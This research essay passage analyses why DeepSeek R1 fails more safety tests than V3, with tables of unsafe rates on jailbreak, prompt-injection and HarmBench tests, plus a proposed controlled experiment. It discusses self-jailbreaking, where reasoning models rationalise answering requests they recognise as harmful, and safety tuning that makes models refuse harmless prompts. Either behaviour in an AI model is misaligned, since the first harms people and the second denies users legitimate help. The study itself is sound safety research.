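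*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) suggests why refusals might be so fragile. On one set of harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Safety training had changed the model's predictions mostly in the first few tokens. Reasoning training changes those tokens too, because the response now begins with a reasoning trace. A model could therefore stop refusing because its responses open differently, regardless of how it reasons.

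Yong and Bach argue that their models had not simply forgotten their safety training. When asked to classify the StrongREJECT requests, the reasoning models called 95% to 99% of them unsafe. In more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, the trace also identified the request as harmful. But recognising harm is weak evidence that a model has kept its training to refuse, since Yong and Bach themselves treat compliance and perceived harm as nearly independent directions in their measurements.

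The main comparison in *Self-Jailbreaking* doesn't control for the effects of fine-tuning in general. A better test would fine-tune the Qwen chat model on the same 1,000 problems with short solutions and no traces. If its unsafe rate also rose to about 80%, fine-tuning in general would be the cause, but if it stayed near 5%, the cause would be the long traces.

For R1, forgetting could matter mainly in the 1,300 reasoning-only steps of its last stage, since V3-Base had few refusals to forget.

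### Llama 3.3 trained on R1's examples

Zhou and colleagues compared Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's chat model, with R1-70B, its distilled version, which was trained on R1's supervised data but without R1's safety rewards. The table gives both models' unsafe rates and, for comparison, the gap between V3 and R1 on the same tests.

| Test | Llama 3.3 (%) | R1-70B (%) | R1-70B minus Llama 3.3 (points) | R1 minus V3 (points) |
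|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 47.1 | 54.0 | +6.9 | −12.8 |
| Cyberattacks | 72.9 | 77.7 | +4.8 | +7.2 |
| Code interpreter | 29.6 | 56.8 | +27.2 | +32.6 |
| Phishing conversations | 96.0 | 100.0 | +4.0 | 0.0 |
| Prompt injection | 25.1 | 39.0 | +13.9 | +6.0 |
| WildGuard jailbreaks | 82.1 | 74.6 | −7.5 | −10.6 |

Training on R1's examples made Llama less safe on direct requests. The gap is more than seven standard errors on AIR-Bench but only about 1.5 on cyberattacks. Within AIR-Bench, Llama 3.3 was more than 20 points safer than R1-70B on categories such as security risks but 11 points less safe on hate and toxicity.

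Jailbreaks succeeded less often against R1-70B than against Llama, by about 3.7 standard errors. Zhou and colleagues also imply a different unsafe rate for R1-70B on this test, 71.3%, which would make the improvement larger. R1-70B did not simply refuse more of everything, since it fully answered 94.8% of harmless look-alike requests, compared with 96.8% for Llama. Forgetting alone would probably make a model worse under jailbreaks too, so something in R1's data seems to have helped. Perhaps it gave the model more chance to detect disguised requests, or perhaps the general examples included refusals.

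The last two columns are surprisingly similar on the code interpreter and WildGuard tests. Training Llama on R1's supervised data was enough to make it much worse on the code interpreter test and better on WildGuard, so R1's reward models may not be needed to explain why R1 differs from V3 on either test.

AIR-Bench is the exception. R1 was safer than V3 on it, while R1-70B was less safe than Llama. Most of this reversal comes from the difference between the two baselines, since V3 was 14.1 points less safe than Llama. R1's safety rewards might have contributed, but R1 was only 5.6 points safer than R1-70B.

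Comparing R1 with R1-70B gives a rough idea of what R1's last stage of training added. In the StrongREJECT test by Jiang and colleagues, R1 failed on 15.3% of direct requests and R1-70B on 44.7%. The two were much closer under jailbreaks, on both WildGuard and WildJailbreak. R1's safety rewards may therefore have helped with direct requests but hardly with jailbreaks, as one would expect if few of its harmlessness prompts were jailbreaks. This comparison is only suggestive, because R1 is also nearly ten times as large and started from a different base.

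### Adding safety data to a fixed reasoning model

Another way to study the weights term is to keep the reasoning training unchanged and add only safety data. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) compares DeepSeek's 7B distilled Qwen model with two safety-tuned versions. One was trained on the STAR-1 examples, and the other with SafePath, a method described in *SAFEPATH* (2025) that trains a model to begin its trace with a short phrase about safety when a prompt is harmful.

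| | Unsafe, request stated (%) | Unsafe, request split into pieces (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 28.0 | 65.8 | 1.6 |
| With SafePath | 0.0 | 17.7 | 41.2 |
| With STAR-1 | 0.0 | 45.0 | 36.4 |

For the middle column, Fu and colleagues split each harmful request into fragments, none of which stated the full request, and asked the model to describe the procedure the fragments implied. Their judge counted only the most harmful answers as unsafe, so the rates would be higher under Yong and Bach's threshold.

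Training on either kind of safety data eliminated failures on explicitly stated harmful requests, but the model then refused far more harmless ones. Assuming Fu and colleagues used the standard set of 250 harmless prompts, refusals rose from 4 to 103 with SafePath and to 91 with STAR-1. These prompts, such as one asking how to kill a computer process, resemble harmful requests, so the refusal rates would be lower in ordinary use.

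The extra refusals may come from the training data. According to *SAFEPATH*, the 7B model trained only on safety prompts, while an 8B version also trained on reasoning problems. *STAR-1* proposes a way to reduce its own over-refusal. A model rewrites the 1,000 harmful requests as similar-looking harmless ones, R1 answers them, and GPT-4o helps filter out responses that refuse or are unsafe. Adding the remaining examples to the training data should teach a model when not to refuse.

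The side effects of safety training also vary a lot between models. In *STAR-S* (2026), a distilled Qwen model of 14 billion parameters refused 10.4% of the harmless prompts before any safety tuning and 14.4% after training on STAR-1. The test used only 250 prompts, so that rise could easily be chance. Training on RealSafe-R1, another safety dataset, raised the rate to 18.8%, while *STAR-S*'s own method resulted in a rate of 9.6%. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that STAR-1 also lowered the average reasoning accuracy of DeepSeek's 8B distilled model from 67.7% to 64.5%. Training that model on safety examples it had generated itself left its accuracy at 67.6% but improved its safety less.

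A small amount of safety data can evidently change a reasoning model's unsafe rate by more than most of the measured gaps between V3 and R1, so a modest difference in safety data could explain those gaps. V3 and R1 both fully answered at least 96% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so neither seems to have had safety training as indiscriminate as the 7B model's.

### Microsoft's retrained R1

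The best test on the full-size model comes from Microsoft, which released a retrained R1 in April 2025. According to the model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, Microsoft used 110,000 safety examples from a public dataset and about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics that R1 tends to censor or treat with bias. R1 generated the reasoning traces and answers for both sets. The card doesn't explain how Microsoft kept R1's own unsafe answers out of the safety examples.

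Microsoft compared the result with R1 and with R1-1776, a version that Perplexity had retrained to answer censored questions. The test used 320 HarmBench requests. The published percentages are consistent with 159 standard requests, 81 that come with a supporting passage of text, and 80 about copyright. Unsafe rates for the final answers, in per cent, were:

| Requests | R1 | R1-1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
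|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.8 | 28.9 | 12.6 |
| With supporting text | 49.4 | 55.6 | 32.1 |
| Copyright | 75.0 | 78.7 | 26.3 |
| All | 44.1 | 48.1 | 20.9 |

Retraining cut R1's unsafe rate by more than half, but much of the drop came from copyright requests. On the counts above, MAI-DS-R1 gave 74 fewer unsafe answers than R1, and 39 of those were about copyright. On the other 240 requests, the rate fell from 33.8% to 19.2%, a drop of 14.6 points, or about 3.7 standard errors. It fell from 18.9% to 1.9% for illegal activities, but only from 51.9% to 38.5% for cybercrime. The traces also became safer.

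R1 scored 73.3% on AIME 2024 both before and after the safety training, and its scores on most other tests barely changed, so it could be made considerably safer without giving up its reasoning ability. The 14.6-point drop is slightly larger than the 12-point gap between V3 and R1 that Marjanović and colleagues found on HarmBench, excluding copyright requests. More safety data might therefore have closed that gap, although this doesn't establish that too little safety data caused it.

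Microsoft added other examples besides safety data, and R1-1776 is a rough control for their effect. Perplexity's retraining raised the share of blocked questions that the model answered from 30.7% to 99.1%, but R1-1776's unsafe rate on HarmBench was only 4 points above R1's, a difference of about one standard error. Uncensoring R1 evidently doesn't make it safer, so MAI-DS-R1's improvement probably came from the safety examples. R1-1776 is also evidence against the strongest version of the forgetting explanation, because it kept most of its refusals of harmful requests after further fine-tuning.

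Microsoft reports no test on harmless requests, which is the main gap in its evaluation. Given what happened to the 7B model, some of MAI-DS-R1's gain could come from refusing more requests of every kind.

### R1-Zero, V3-Base and merged weights

There seem to be no published safety tests of R1-Zero or V3-Base, although DeepSeek released the weights of both. Of the available pairs of models, these two come closest to showing the effect of reasoning training without safety data. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a template that describes an assistant who thinks and then answers, and V3-Base with that template is exactly the model that R1-Zero's training started from. An evaluator could therefore compare the two simply by putting the template before every harmful request.

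If R1-Zero refused less often than V3-Base, reasoning training would have weakened whatever tendency to refuse V3-Base had learned from web text. The effect could be hard to detect, because a refusal rate that starts near zero has little room to fall. The evaluator would also need to count refusals separately from useless answers. V3-Base may ramble where R1-Zero gives a working plan, and the rate of unsafe answers alone would make R1-Zero's greater ability look like a loss of safety.

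Merged models offer a different opportunity. Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly of Experts*, combined the weights of V3-0324 and R1. In the simplest version, each merged weight is

W = (1 − λ) × W(V3-0324) + λ × W(R1)

where λ is R1's share. All the mixtures worked, and general ability changed smoothly with λ. The traces did not. Klagges and colleagues made every response start with the marker that opens a trace, then checked whether the model ever closed it. Models with an R1 share of 0.504 or more usually did, and those with a smaller share generally did not.

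That threshold could be useful for a safety experiment. Two models with R1 shares just below and just above it have almost the same weights, but only the one above reasons in R1's style. If the unsafe rate jumped at the threshold, the reasoning trace would be the likely cause. If the rate changed steadily as R1's share increased, the cause would more likely be in the weights, but the experiment couldn't show whether reasoning training or safety training was responsible, because λ mixes in both. V3-0324 also differs from the original V3.

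Klagges and colleagues tested the merged models on mathematics, conversation and code, but not on safety. Their company, TNG, released one as R1T Chimera, which combines R1's routed experts (parts of the network that each process only some of the tokens) with the rest of V3-0324. For the model's risks, TNG's *DeepSeek R1T Chimera* (2025) refers users to Microsoft's guidelines for MAI-DS-R1. The only related measurement seems to be one that TNG cites for a later merge, R1T2. SpeechMap, a project that tests whether models will write about contentious subjects, found R1T2 much more reserved than R1T but less so than R1-0528. SpeechMap's test concerns political speech more than dangerous requests, and R1-1776 suggests that a model's handling of the two can change separately.

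### The missing experiment

Splitting the weights term properly would require training four models from V3-Base. Two would train on long reasoning traces and two on short solutions to the same problems. Within each pair, one model would then go through V3's safety stage and the other through R1's. All four would get the same general chat data. The results might look like this, with invented unsafe rates.

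| | V3's safety stage | R1's safety stage |
|---|---|---|
| Short solutions | A = 20% | B = 25% |
| Long traces | C = 30% | D = 50% |

Model A resembles V3 and model D resembles R1, so comparing the released models comes close to measuring only the 30-point difference between A and D. The other differences would be much more informative.

| Comparison | Result (points) | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
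| C − A | +10 | Effect of long reasoning with V3's safety stage |
| D − B | +25 | Effect of long reasoning with R1's safety stage |
| B − A | +5 | Effect of changing the safety stage in a short-solution model |
| D − C | +20 | Effect of changing the safety stage in a long-trace model |
| (D − B) − (C − A) | +15 | How far the effect of reasoning depends on the safety stage |

In this example, how much of the 30-point gap is due to reasoning depends on the order of the changes. Changing the reasoning first attributes 10 points to reasoning and 20 to the safety stage, while changing the safety stage first attributes 25 to reasoning and 5 to the safety stage. Long traces would do little harm with V3's safety stage and a lot with R1's, so an accurate account would have to report both figures for reasoning.

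The long-trace models should also answer with their traces off. The difference between C without a trace and A would give the effect of reasoning training on the weights, and the difference between C with and without a trace would give the effect of the trace at answer time. Both long-trace models would need some training examples without traces, including harmful requests, so that an empty trace is not unfamiliar to them.

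The experimenters would have to decide whether V3's reward for model C should score the trace along with the answer, as R1's safety reward model does. They would also need harmless prompts, to tell better judgement from more refusal. With 1,000 harmful prompts and unsafe rates around 30%, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points for a comparison of two models and 3 for the last row of the table. Repeating the training would be better still, because two runs of the same recipe can differ.

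Only DeepSeek has the two safety stages, which is probably a bigger obstacle than the amount of computing needed. If each short-solution model took as much computing as V3's post-training and each long-trace model as much as R1's, the total would be about 92,000 GPU hours, a small fraction of what pretraining V3-Base took.

Outsiders could run a smaller version of such an experiment on a fully open family of models. OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a natural choice because its chat and reasoning models share a base and the institute publishes the data and checkpoints for each stage. Testing the existing checkpoints would show when refusals appear and disappear, but varying reasoning and safety data separately would still require retraining a stage. Models with a thinking switch are a weaker substitute. In *FlagEval Findings Report*, DeepSeek-V3.1 failed on 28.3% of direct prompts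 with thinking off and 26.7% with it on, but both modes use the same weights, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of changing the training.

DeepSeek could answer part of the question without more training by testing checkpoints it never released. Testing Dev3, the model after R1's second supervised stage, would show how much R1 had learned to refuse from examples alone. Testing a checkpoint from step 1,300 of the last stage would show whether reinforcement learning on reasoning problems then weakened those refusals. Comparing that checkpoint with the finished R1 would show what the final 400 steps restored. But all these checkpoints had learned from long traces, so none could replace the short-solution models.
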